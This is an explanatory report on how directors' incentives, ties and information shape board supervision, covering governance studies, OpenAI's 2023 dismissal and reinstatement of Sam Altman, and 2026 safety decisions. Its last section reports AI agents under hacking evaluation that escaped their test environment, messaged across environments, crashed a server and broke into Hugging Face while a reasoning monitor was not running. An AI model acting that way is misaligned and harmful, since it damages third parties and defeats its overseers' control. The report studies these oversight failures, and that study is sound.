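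Some of the most recent research examines how directors and companies respond when others are punished. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, an article in *Management Science*, found that Chinese independent directors became more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalised someone in their network of fellow directors for negligence. The change lasted, and it was stronger when the two directors shared a profession or gender, according to the working paper by Ding and his co-authors. This design gives better evidence of cause than comparing bold and timid directors, since the penalty fell on someone else. *Punish one, teach a hundred* (D'Acunto, Weber and Xie, 2025) found a related effect on companies. State-owned companies cut back their loan guarantees to related parties after regulators punished other companies over such guarantees.

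Independent directors in China had good reason to watch their companies closely. Of those at companies that regulators had sanctioned, 43.9% received some personal penalty, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting reduced a director's chance of a penalty to about 31%. Directors of Delaware companies face much less personal risk because company charters usually protect them from paying damages for careless decisions.

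Directors may also care about the position itself. *Time for Me to Fly* (Boivie, Graffin and Pollock, 2012) found that directors of large companies were less likely to leave when the seat brought prestige and influence, and when they identified with the role. People who value a seat for these reasons may work hard at it, but they also risk losing it if they antagonise whoever controls their reappointment.

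### Friends and appointees of the chief executive

Delaware's judges treated social ties as a threat to independence in the Oracle case, and later research supports that view. In *It pays to have friends* (2009), Hwang and Kim studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. By the usual tests, 87% of boards had an independent majority, but this fell to 62% when they stopped counting as independent any director who shared enough background with the chief executive, such as a university, home region or military service. Boards that also met this stricter standard paid their chief executives less and tied pay and dismissal more closely to results. This is consistent with friendship weakening supervision, although powerful chief executives may secure both high pay and friendly directors.

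In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012) studied stock analysts who later became directors of companies they had covered. Before they joined, 82% of their recommendations on those companies were to buy, compared with about 57% of other analysts' recommendations. The appointed analysts had also been relatively poor forecasters. They counted as independent under the formal rules, but the companies had chosen people who already admired them. Few directors are former analysts, so the percentages may not apply to other directors.

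Appointment may matter even without an earlier relationship. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) examined the roughly 1,500 companies in the main S&P indices between 1996 and 2010. They used "co-opted" for directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% were co-opted, including many of the independent ones.

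Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs when their company's shares do badly. This link was about two-thirds weaker when the share of co-opted directors, those appointed after the chief executive took office, was one standard deviation above average (roughly 79% instead of 47%). It almost disappeared when the whole board was co-opted. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay and invested more in buildings and equipment. The overall share of independent directors explained very little, but a larger share of independent directors who predated the chief executive was associated with closer supervision.

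A successful chief executive stays longer and so sees more directors join, which could create a misleading correlation. Coles and colleagues therefore adjusted for the length of the chief executive's tenure. They also used 2002 exchange rules that forced some companies to appoint more independent directors. Because these directors joined after the chief executive, they raised co-option for a reason unrelated to performance. The results largely held in these tests.

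One weakness of the study is that it treats every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out, though the Israeli minutes show how hard it is to do better from public records. Its measure of co-option also fits founder-led companies badly. It would count all of Anthropic's outside directors as co-opted, because Dario Amodei has led the company since it began, yet the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose most of them.

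### What outside directors know

A director with excellent incentives can still make bad decisions if they lack information. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, studied rule changes that forced some American companies to add outside directors. On average, the additions had little effect on performance, but performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand and worsened at companies that were hard for outsiders to understand.

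The researchers judged how hard a company was to understand using data on stock analysts, such as how many followed it and how much their profit forecasts differed. These measures are a reasonable guide to financial information but a poor guide to whether a director can assess a technical danger. Dozens of analysts may follow an AI developer's revenue while only its own staff understand how a new model behaves. An independent majority on its board could question a budget well and still be poor at questioning a safety test.

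### Boards with little money at stake

The directors of the Israeli companies had almost no financial reason to please anyone. They received between $185 and $350 for each meeting, whatever the result, and their reappointment did not depend on their performance or the company's. They still opposed the chief executive in only about one decision in forty. Removing financial incentives does not seem enough to make directors oppose a chief executive often. But these directors were legally bound to run their companies on business principles, so they had no competing public mission to defend.

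The best-studied companies under charitable control are in Denmark, where foundations own or control several large businesses, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A foundation has no owners who could take its profits, and its directors cannot sell the company for their own benefit. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners did no worse than others, although economists might expect such companies to be badly run.

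*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other owners. Patience is useful in a board that may have to delay a product. The lower management turnover is harder to interpret, since it could come from good appointments or weak supervision.

The separation between a foundation and its company seems to matter to the company's performance. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) measured this separation in a group of Danish companies, using factors such as whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies more distant from their foundations earned higher returns on their assets. Hansmann and Thomsen think that distance leads a foundation's directors to judge the company as an outside owner would, instead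 of defending decisions they helped to make. The finding is a correlation, and success was measured by profit, but it is relevant to OpenAI, where most of the charity's directors also run the company they supervise.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation shows how forceful such an owner can be. It holds a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but about three-quarters of the votes. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation demanded that it replace more directors than the board wanted. The chairman, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors agreed to leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chairman and a former chief executive of the company, succeeded Lund the following month.

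A foundation's directors can therefore act decisively without a personal stake. But the foundation was trying to make the company more successful, as Danish foundations' charters often require, and its charitable grants depend largely on the company's earnings. None of this research tests whether directors without shares will give up large profits to protect strangers, as an AI board's mission may require.

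### Self-interest and disclosure in experiments

People tend to exaggerate how much self-interest drives others. In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, Miller and Ratner (1998) asked students whether they would give blood, either for $15 or for nothing. About 73% agreed when offered the money and 63% without it. Other students guessed 62% and 33%, a much larger difference. Brick and colleagues (2021) replicated two of the original studies, with their plans registered in advance.

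The experiments are a reason to be cautious when a director's shareholding seems to explain everything about a vote, but they do not show that large holdings are harmless. A billion dollars could considerably affect a director's view of a risky product, even if fifteen dollars has little effect on a student's willingness to help a patient. The experiments show that observers often overestimate the influence of money, but observers could underestimate the influence of much larger sums.

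Disclosure, a standard remedy for conflicts of interest, can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, each with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. The advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate guesses, about $20 when they earned more for high guesses, and about $24 when they also had to disclose that incentive. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough, so their estimates were less accurate.

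Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, or may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports similar effects in later experiments with house prices. But the result depends on whether advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down the payment that created the conflict. Many did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it, and their advice improved.

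These experiments suggest that a board does better to remove a conflict than merely to announce it. A director who tells colleagues that he owns shares in a supplier and then argues for its bid resembles the advisers with the coins. If the rule leads him to sell the shares or leave the room, the danger is much smaller. One important difference is that directors deal with one another for years and can check whether earlier advice was sound, while the strangers guessing the value of a jar could not.

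### From an average effect to a single vote

Suppose a director dissents on 2% of proposals, and an incentive doubles that rate to 4%. Doubling would be a large effect in medicine or public policy. Over 10,000 votes, it would produce 200 extra dissents, which a researcher with good data could easily detect.

An incentive that doubled directors' rate of dissent from 2% to 4% would be almost useless for predicting the next vote. The best forecast would be approval whether or not a director had the incentive, and it would be right 96% of the time for directors with the incentive and 98% of the time for those without it. Dissent would become the better guess only if the incentive multiplied the 2% rate by more than 25.

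| Dissent without the incentive | Dissent if the rate doubles | Best forecast for a director with the incentive | How often that forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Approve | 99.8% |
| 2% | 4% | Approve | 96% |
| 34% | 68% | Dissent | 68% |

The first row is close to the real dissent rate for independent directors in China, judging roughly from Jiang and colleagues' figures. The last row starts from the rate they found on proposals that had already divided the independent directors. An incentive that doubled that rate would change the forecast, but few of the characteristics they studied come close to doubling it. Being a lawyer, one of the strongest, would raise a 34% likelihood of dissent only to about 50%.

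Directors' incentives are therefore more useful to an outsider who knows that a proposal is contested. Before that, the most useful information is that boards approve nearly every proposal. A regulator choosing which of several hundred boards to inspect could still use a doubled rate, because it needs to be right only on average.

Directors' individual incentives are even less useful for predicting what the whole board will decide. On a board of nine, five directors must dissent to defeat a proposal. If each had a 4% chance of dissenting, independently of the others, a proposal would be defeated about once in 90,000 votes. Real boards reject proposals more often than this because directors hear the same bad news and persuade one another. Predicting a board's decision therefore requires information about the proposal and the discussion as well as each director's finances.

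### How far the results apply to mission-bound boards

The findings about appointment and friendship probably apply best to AI developers, because a director's relationship with the chief executive can affect supervision whatever the company's purpose. A director who owes a seat to the chief executive may find questioning a safety decision as uncomfortable as questioning a pay award. The research is less useful where a charity or trust appoints the directors, although its members may consult the chief executive first.

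Findings about financial incentives are harder to apply to AI developers. Most studies count a board as effective if it serves shareholders, for instance by dismissing the head of an unprofitable company. Owning more shares may make a director better at protecting returns but worse at protecting a public mission. The same evidence could therefore support giving stock to directors of an ordinary company and barring members of a safety committee from holding it.

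A director's reputation depends on who is judging it. In China, some directors who dissented gained seats at other companies, which suggests that at least some employers valued a strict supervisor. To predict an AI company director's vote from a concern for reputation, an outsider would also need to know whose opinion the director values.

The decisions also differ. Chinese and Israeli boards voted mostly on investments, contracts, accounts and appointments, which they had done many times before. A vote on releasing a dangerous AI model is rarer and may have far higher stakes for people outside the company. Studies of routine votes cannot establish whether directors would be more willing to object in such a case or more inclined to defer to the few people who understand the technology.

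None of this research measures what directors believe about catastrophic risk. This matters little at most companies, where few directors think their product could threaten humanity. But on an AI developer's board, such beliefs could affect directors' decisions more than their shares, careers or friendships do.

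## What does the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman show about incentives?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Boards rarely have to give detailed reasons for such decisions, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI led most of the people involved to testify under oath, in depositions in 2025 or at the trial in spring 2026.

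Sworn testimony is better evidence than the press reports of the time, but all the main witnesses had a personal stake in the matter. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had lost their seats and were defending their own decision. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who were senior executives in 2023, now run AI companies of their own. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever still owns OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion.

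### How the board dismissed Altman

Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, testified that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. He thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Several directors then left for various reasons, which reduced the board to six. They were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three people who did not work there: Toner, an AI policy researcher; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive.

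The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He sent it in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

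Sutskever knew much of this only secondhand. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. He repeated her claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap whether it was true. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several employees, but he did not know whether they had. He testified that he had believed Murati completely and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

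The accusations may still be true despite these gaps. Murati had witnessed some of the events and stood by her criticisms under oath, and the three outsiders already had their own doubts. But directors who read one executive's complaints about another without hearing a reply cannot easily tell whether the chief executive is dishonest or the managers are just feuding.

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the dismissal on 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president within hours. In public, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

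Support for the decision collapsed over the weekend. Murati wanted Altman back and pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and the rest of the staff. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

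More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his role, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

### The contact with Anthropic

The same weekend, OpenAI's directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever testified that either Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her, and that the plan was for Anthropic's leaders to take over OpenAI. He was on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He opposed the merger but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

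After Sutskever's deposition was released, Toner wrote on social media that she had not made the call happen and disputed his recollection that the others favoured a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever, unlike Toner, was under oath, but he was unsure of several details, including who had approached whom. Neither denies that the call took place.

### Altman's return and the WilmerHale review

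Investors led by Microsoft pressed for Altman's reinstatement, and the directors agreed to it late on 21 November (Fortune, 2023). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined them.

McCauley had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial. Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the crisis, and she recalled that Taylor had mentioned knowing Altman for a long time. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers.

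Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman rejoined the board that month.

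OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, testified that her main worry was that the investigators had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Zilis is not a neutral witness either, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

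### The directors' reasons

Toner testified that no single event led to the dismissal. She described a pattern concerning Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight", in the words that Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) quote in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When lawyers asked her about particular incidents, she confirmed that six had contributed, which Heath (2026) lists in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*:

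- Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told directors that a safety board had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model, which they came to believe was untrue.
- He did not tell them that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a safety review.
- He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
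- He falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review.

The accusation about GPT-4 Turbo has the best support. In her deposition, Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the legal advice, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Sutskever's testimony adds little, because he heard the story from Murati and did not know whether the model was eventually reviewed.

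The complaint about ChatGPT is less clear. Toner learned of the launch from Twitter, and Zilis testified that the whole board had objected strongly to the lack of notice. But OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, based on technology that developers could already use, and few people expected it to be so popular. Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention. Toner was used to the board knowing little, so she concluded that he did not want to help it supervise him.

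Four of McCauley's six incidents concern safety oversight, which seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause of the dismissal. Both accounts can be right if the directors were worried about Altman's truthfulness about safety reviews rather than the danger of those particular products. For a charity with a safety mission, that distinction may not matter much. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, said that a board could not accept a false claim about a safety review even if the model later proved safe.

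Toner described several other incidents that affected the board's independence. In April 2023, Altman told the board that D'Angelo should leave because he had a conflict of interest over Poe, Quora's chatbot service, which also used rivals' models. The directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable only when a director was closely involved with a company training competing models, and Quora was not training any. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively.

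The directors also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, which invested in other companies. They found out after D'Angelo heard about possible conflicts of interest from other guests at a dinner and asked questions. Toner objected that Altman had sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in his name temporarily, for convenience, and that he did not profit from it.

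Meanwhile, the board could not agree on new members. It considered four AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, who joined in 2026. Toner testified that Altman preferred candidates with commercial start-up experience and contributed to the deadlock. Altman also suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

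Altman disputed testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Taylor, who has worked with him since the crisis, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the jury later ruled in OpenAI's favour. The jury was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

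### What the six directors had at stake

| Director | OpenAI shares | Outside interests and ties | Dismissal | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | None directly; a small indirect stake | Large holdings in other companies, some of them OpenAI's suppliers | Did not take part | Chief executive again after five days; back on the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | A large stake, worth nearly $30 billion in 2026 | Helion shares, according to Zilis; close ally of Altman | Did not take part | President again, without a board seat |
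| Ilya Sutskever | Reportedly about $4 billion in vested shares | Longstanding colleague of Brockman | For | Backed Altman's return within three days; left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | None known | Runs Quora, a customer that also sells access to rivals' models | For | Still a director |
| Helen Toner | None known | Once worked for a funder whose co-founder is married to Anthropic's president | For | Left the board; still defends the decision |
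| Tasha McCauley | None known | None known | For | Left the board; still defends the decision |

Brockman also testified that his main motive had been OpenAI's mission and that becoming a billionaire was secondary. He did not have to choose between the two when the board dismissed Altman, because the other directors did not ask him to vote.

### Money

Financial interests appear to fit the votes fairly well. The three directors without known shares all voted for dismissal, and Sutskever, the only one of the three executives to join them, later changed sides. His first vote is the exception, since he appears to have had more money at risk than any of the other three who voted for dismissal.

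The $4 billion figure comes from a text message that Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent while Microsoft was discussing whether to hire most of OpenAI's staff. He estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares or $29 billion with them. He made this estimate in a crisis, and it is hard to reconcile with the $7 billion stake that Sutskever disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold in between, so the stake should have grown far more if he had sold none of it. He may have sold much of it, or Lightcap's figure may have been too high.

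Even so, Sutskever cast a vote that could have cost him a fortune. He may not have expected that loss, since he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal. If he had thought there was a 1% chance that removing Altman would destroy OpenAI, his expected loss on $4 billion in shares would have been $40 million. If the employees' revolt raised that chance to 50%, his expected loss would have become $2 billion. The shares could therefore have had little influence on his vote but a large influence on his reversal.

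Sutskever, however, testified that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, and that he had put his life into the company and cared for it. He said that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his equity. Saving the company would also have saved his shares, so his reversal fits both explanations. His first vote is better evidence that money did not control him, but money may still have influenced him three days later.

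### The mission, and what would serve it

All four directors' votes to remove Altman are consistent with loyalty to OpenAI's mission. McCauley testified that the charity's structure depended on leaders who kept the board informed, and that the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever also valued long-term safety research highly. But directors who cared about the mission could disagree about what it required.

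In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that allowing this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no. An outsider who knew only that both directors were committed to the same mission could not have predicted which of them would change sides, because their decisions also depended on what they thought would happen if OpenAI collapsed.

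### Ties to a rival

OpenAI's lawyers asked Sutskever about Toner's links to Anthropic. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. In October 2023 she published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he supported asking her to leave the board, but a few weeks later they both voted to dismiss Altman.

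The merger talks are consistent with the suspicion that Toner favoured Anthropic, particularly if Sutskever remembers them correctly. They may also have a more innocent explanation, since the directors urgently needed new leaders they trusted on safety and OpenAI's charter already allowed for helping a safety-conscious competitor. Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer, had also given OpenAI $30 million, so it had links to both companies. None of this explains why McCauley or Sutskever voted for dismissal.

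D'Angelo's connection was through Quora. On 6 November, OpenAI had announced a shop for custom chatbots that would compete with Quora's Poe. He might have resented this, but Quora also depended on OpenAI as a supplier and could have suffered if OpenAI collapsed. According to Altman's messages to Murati, D'Angelo tried after the dismissal to get his colleagues to agree on a new board under which Altman could return. That would be odd if he had wanted to weaken a competitor.

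### Distrust, fear for their seats and inexperience

Distrust of Altman best explains the four votes, and all three directors whose testimony is public gave that explanation. It also explains why Sutskever could change sides without changing his opinion of Altman. He testified that he still thought a company could not reach any grand goal if its executives lacked correct information, but he had concluded that removing Altman would do more damage than keeping him.

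People who dismiss an executive are likely to call him untrustworthy whatever their motives. Murati's evidence is therefore useful, because she wanted Altman to stay and still described him as sometimes deceptive. But she called her concerns "completely management related", which is milder than the directors' case against him.

D'Angelo and Toner may also have wanted to protect their own seats. Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo in April 2023, and by autumn he and Sutskever had discussed removing Toner. But an attempt to expel critical directors is also a legitimate reason to doubt a chief executive, so we cannot tell from the testimony how far the two acted to protect themselves and how far out of concern about oversight. Dismissing Altman was a very risky way for Toner to keep her seat, which she then lost, and this suggests that keeping it may not have been her main motive.

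Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city", and Sutskever blamed the hurried process on the board's inexperience and on poor legal advice. Inexperience and poor advice help to explain how the directors handled the decision, but not why they made it. The charge of inexperience also fits D'Angelo badly, since he had led Quora for more than a decade and had been Facebook's chief technology officer.

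### Why six people cannot settle the question

All four directors who took part voted to dismiss Altman, so there is no dissenting vote to compare with theirs. The other two directors were Altman himself and his closest ally. The executives had more money at stake than the outsiders, but they also knew one another better, spent more time at the company and depended on it for their careers. Any of these differences could have produced the same result.

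Chance could also have led all three outside directors to vote for dismissal. If the four votes for dismissal had fallen at random among the six directors, the three outsiders would all have been among the four in 3 of the 15 possible combinations, or one in five. If Altman is excluded, since he was unlikely to vote to dismiss himself, the probability rises to two in five. Researchers would not accept a result this likely to occur by chance as evidence that shareholdings affect votes.

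Sutskever's reversal is more informative because it allows a comparison of the same person before and after the employees' revolt. But the revolt threatened his shares, his friendships, his reputation and the company he had helped to build all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these threats changed his position.

### What employees stood to lose

The employees had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but many had a great deal of money at stake. According to press reports from the time, Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That was roughly three times its valuation earlier in 2023.

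Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. If Thrive had withdrawn, OpenAI's employees might have waited years for another chance, and if OpenAI had collapsed, their shares could have become almost worthless. The sale went ahead in early 2024, after Altman's return. Lightcap estimated that employees' equity was worth $25 billion, an average of more than $30 million for each of about 770 staff, although early employees must have held much more than recent recruits.

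Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave less risky. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised OpenAI's employees jobs with matching compensation. The number of signatures also protected each signer, because a board that could replace ten engineers could not run the company without 750. Once several hundred people had signed, those who held out risked being left at a nearly empty company.

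Employees may have had reasons other than money to sign. The directors had given them almost no explanation, and many knew and admired Altman. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Competitors were also trying to recruit the staff, according to the Financial Express article *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. This made a collapse more likely and gave people who cared about OpenAI a reason to want a quick settlement. Because nearly everyone signed, the letter does not show whether employees with valuable shares were keener to sign than those with few.

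### What Microsoft wanted

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, its returns were capped at 20 times the first investment and six times each of the others, for a possible total of $92 billion. The cap on the largest investment was due to rise by 20% a year. Because Microsoft's returns depended on OpenAI's researchers, it had reason to keep them together, whoever led them.

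Microsoft was also well prepared to employ OpenAI's staff itself. It had a licence to all of OpenAI's technology short of artificial general intelligence, and it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. Zilis recalled Nadella saying during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Microsoft did not control the board, but it could offer OpenAI's employees a way to continue much the same work.

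Hiring OpenAI's staff could have limited Microsoft's losses if OpenAI collapsed. The offer also made Altman's return more likely, an outcome that was probably cheaper for Microsoft than paying $25 billion for employees' equity. WIRED reports that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for a new OpenAI board and rejected at least two, and that one of the 14 later joined. Nadella described this as making suggestions, but the charity's directors may have found it hard to ignore suggestions from the company offering to hire their entire staff.

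### Why the legal power to dismiss was not enough

OpenAI's bylaws let four directors choose a new chief executive, but the directors could not make employees work for that person. An oil company would still own its wells if its staff resigned, whereas OpenAI's most valuable asset was its researchers' knowledge, and Microsoft already had a licence to much of what they had produced.

The staff's threat to leave would have worked even on directors who cared only about the mission. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the charity would have kept control of a company with hardly any researchers, while the same people continued to develop AI for a company with no charitable duty. A director could reasonably have preferred that an untrustworthy chief executive work under some supervision rather than none. Letting OpenAI collapse would have served the mission only if the disruption slowed dangerous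 work or a more careful developer hired many of the researchers.

The directors also weakened their own position by relying on Murati to provide evidence and then to lead the company, without making sure that she would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati did not want the interim post unless the board could make the dismissal look legitimate, and did not understand that her own support was essential to that. Murati blamed the directors, who in her view had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about their reasons.

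More preparation might have helped. The directors could have interviewed the employees Sutskever named, assembled reasons to show the staff, and found a successor willing to defend the dismissal. But each step would have meant telling more people about the plan, and Sutskever believed the vote would never take place if Altman found out.

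## How have boards decided on safety since then?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta delayed, restricted or shelved AI models and gave safety as a reason. Executives made nearly all of the announcements and said little about what their directors had done. In each case, the board may have ordered the decision, approved a proposal from managers, or not been involved. The best public evidence that directors intervened concerns OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

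### The delays that the SSC requested

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified about its record in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

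Kolter's account suggests that formal requests are only a small part of the committee's influence. The Israeli boards in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study also rarely refused managers outright. Managers who expect hard questions about a model may finish its safety tests before submitting it, and a count of delays would miss that influence.

The testimony is less clear about how far the committee would go when safety is expensive. Not For Private Gain could not find out when or why the SSC requested the two delays. Either could have been a two-day wait for a missing test report or a two-month wait over a dangerous flaw. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept. Kolter also testified while OpenAI was defending its conversion to a for-profit business, and evidence of an active safety committee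 helped the company's case.

### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in

Two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.) Over a weekend in July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI's staff had made several decisions in the preceding weeks that could have prevented this, according to Not For Private Gain:

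- In May, a team noticed that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.
- OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

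OpenAI also acknowledged that the software it uses to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour had not run on these evaluations. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

Employees made these decisions, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. This is the most important gap in the public record of the committee's work. If its members knew in June that agents were escaping and let the tests continue, they failed at the task the attorneys general had kept the committee to do. If nobody told them, they may have been willing to act but had no chance to.

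Kolter has a right to the safety information that the Group's directors receive, but this would not have helped if managers had not told the directors either. Under the Marchand ruling, a board needs a system for learning about the company's central risks. Escapes during testing seem to be such a risk for a developer of models that can hack.

The timing of the committee's reviews may also have mattered. The delays Kolter described concerned reviews of models before their release, but the July break-in happened during internal testing, when a review at the end of development would have come too late. The SSC's authority extends to development, but OpenAI has not published enough about the committee's work to show how often it examines tests still under way.

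OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The advisers included the security firm CrowdStrike. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour. This arrangement is sensible unless the committee had known about the earlier escapes, in which case its members were overseeing an inquiry into events for which they shared responsibility.

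### The training pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several disruptive changes the company made within weeks of the incident. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

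OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring models adds about 20% to the computing power they use.

A purely commercial board would not want to lose several weeks of research to a competitor. But it would also fear a second break-in, which could drive away customers and spoil a stock-market listing. A well-informed investor might therefore also have wanted a short pause to repair the test environments.

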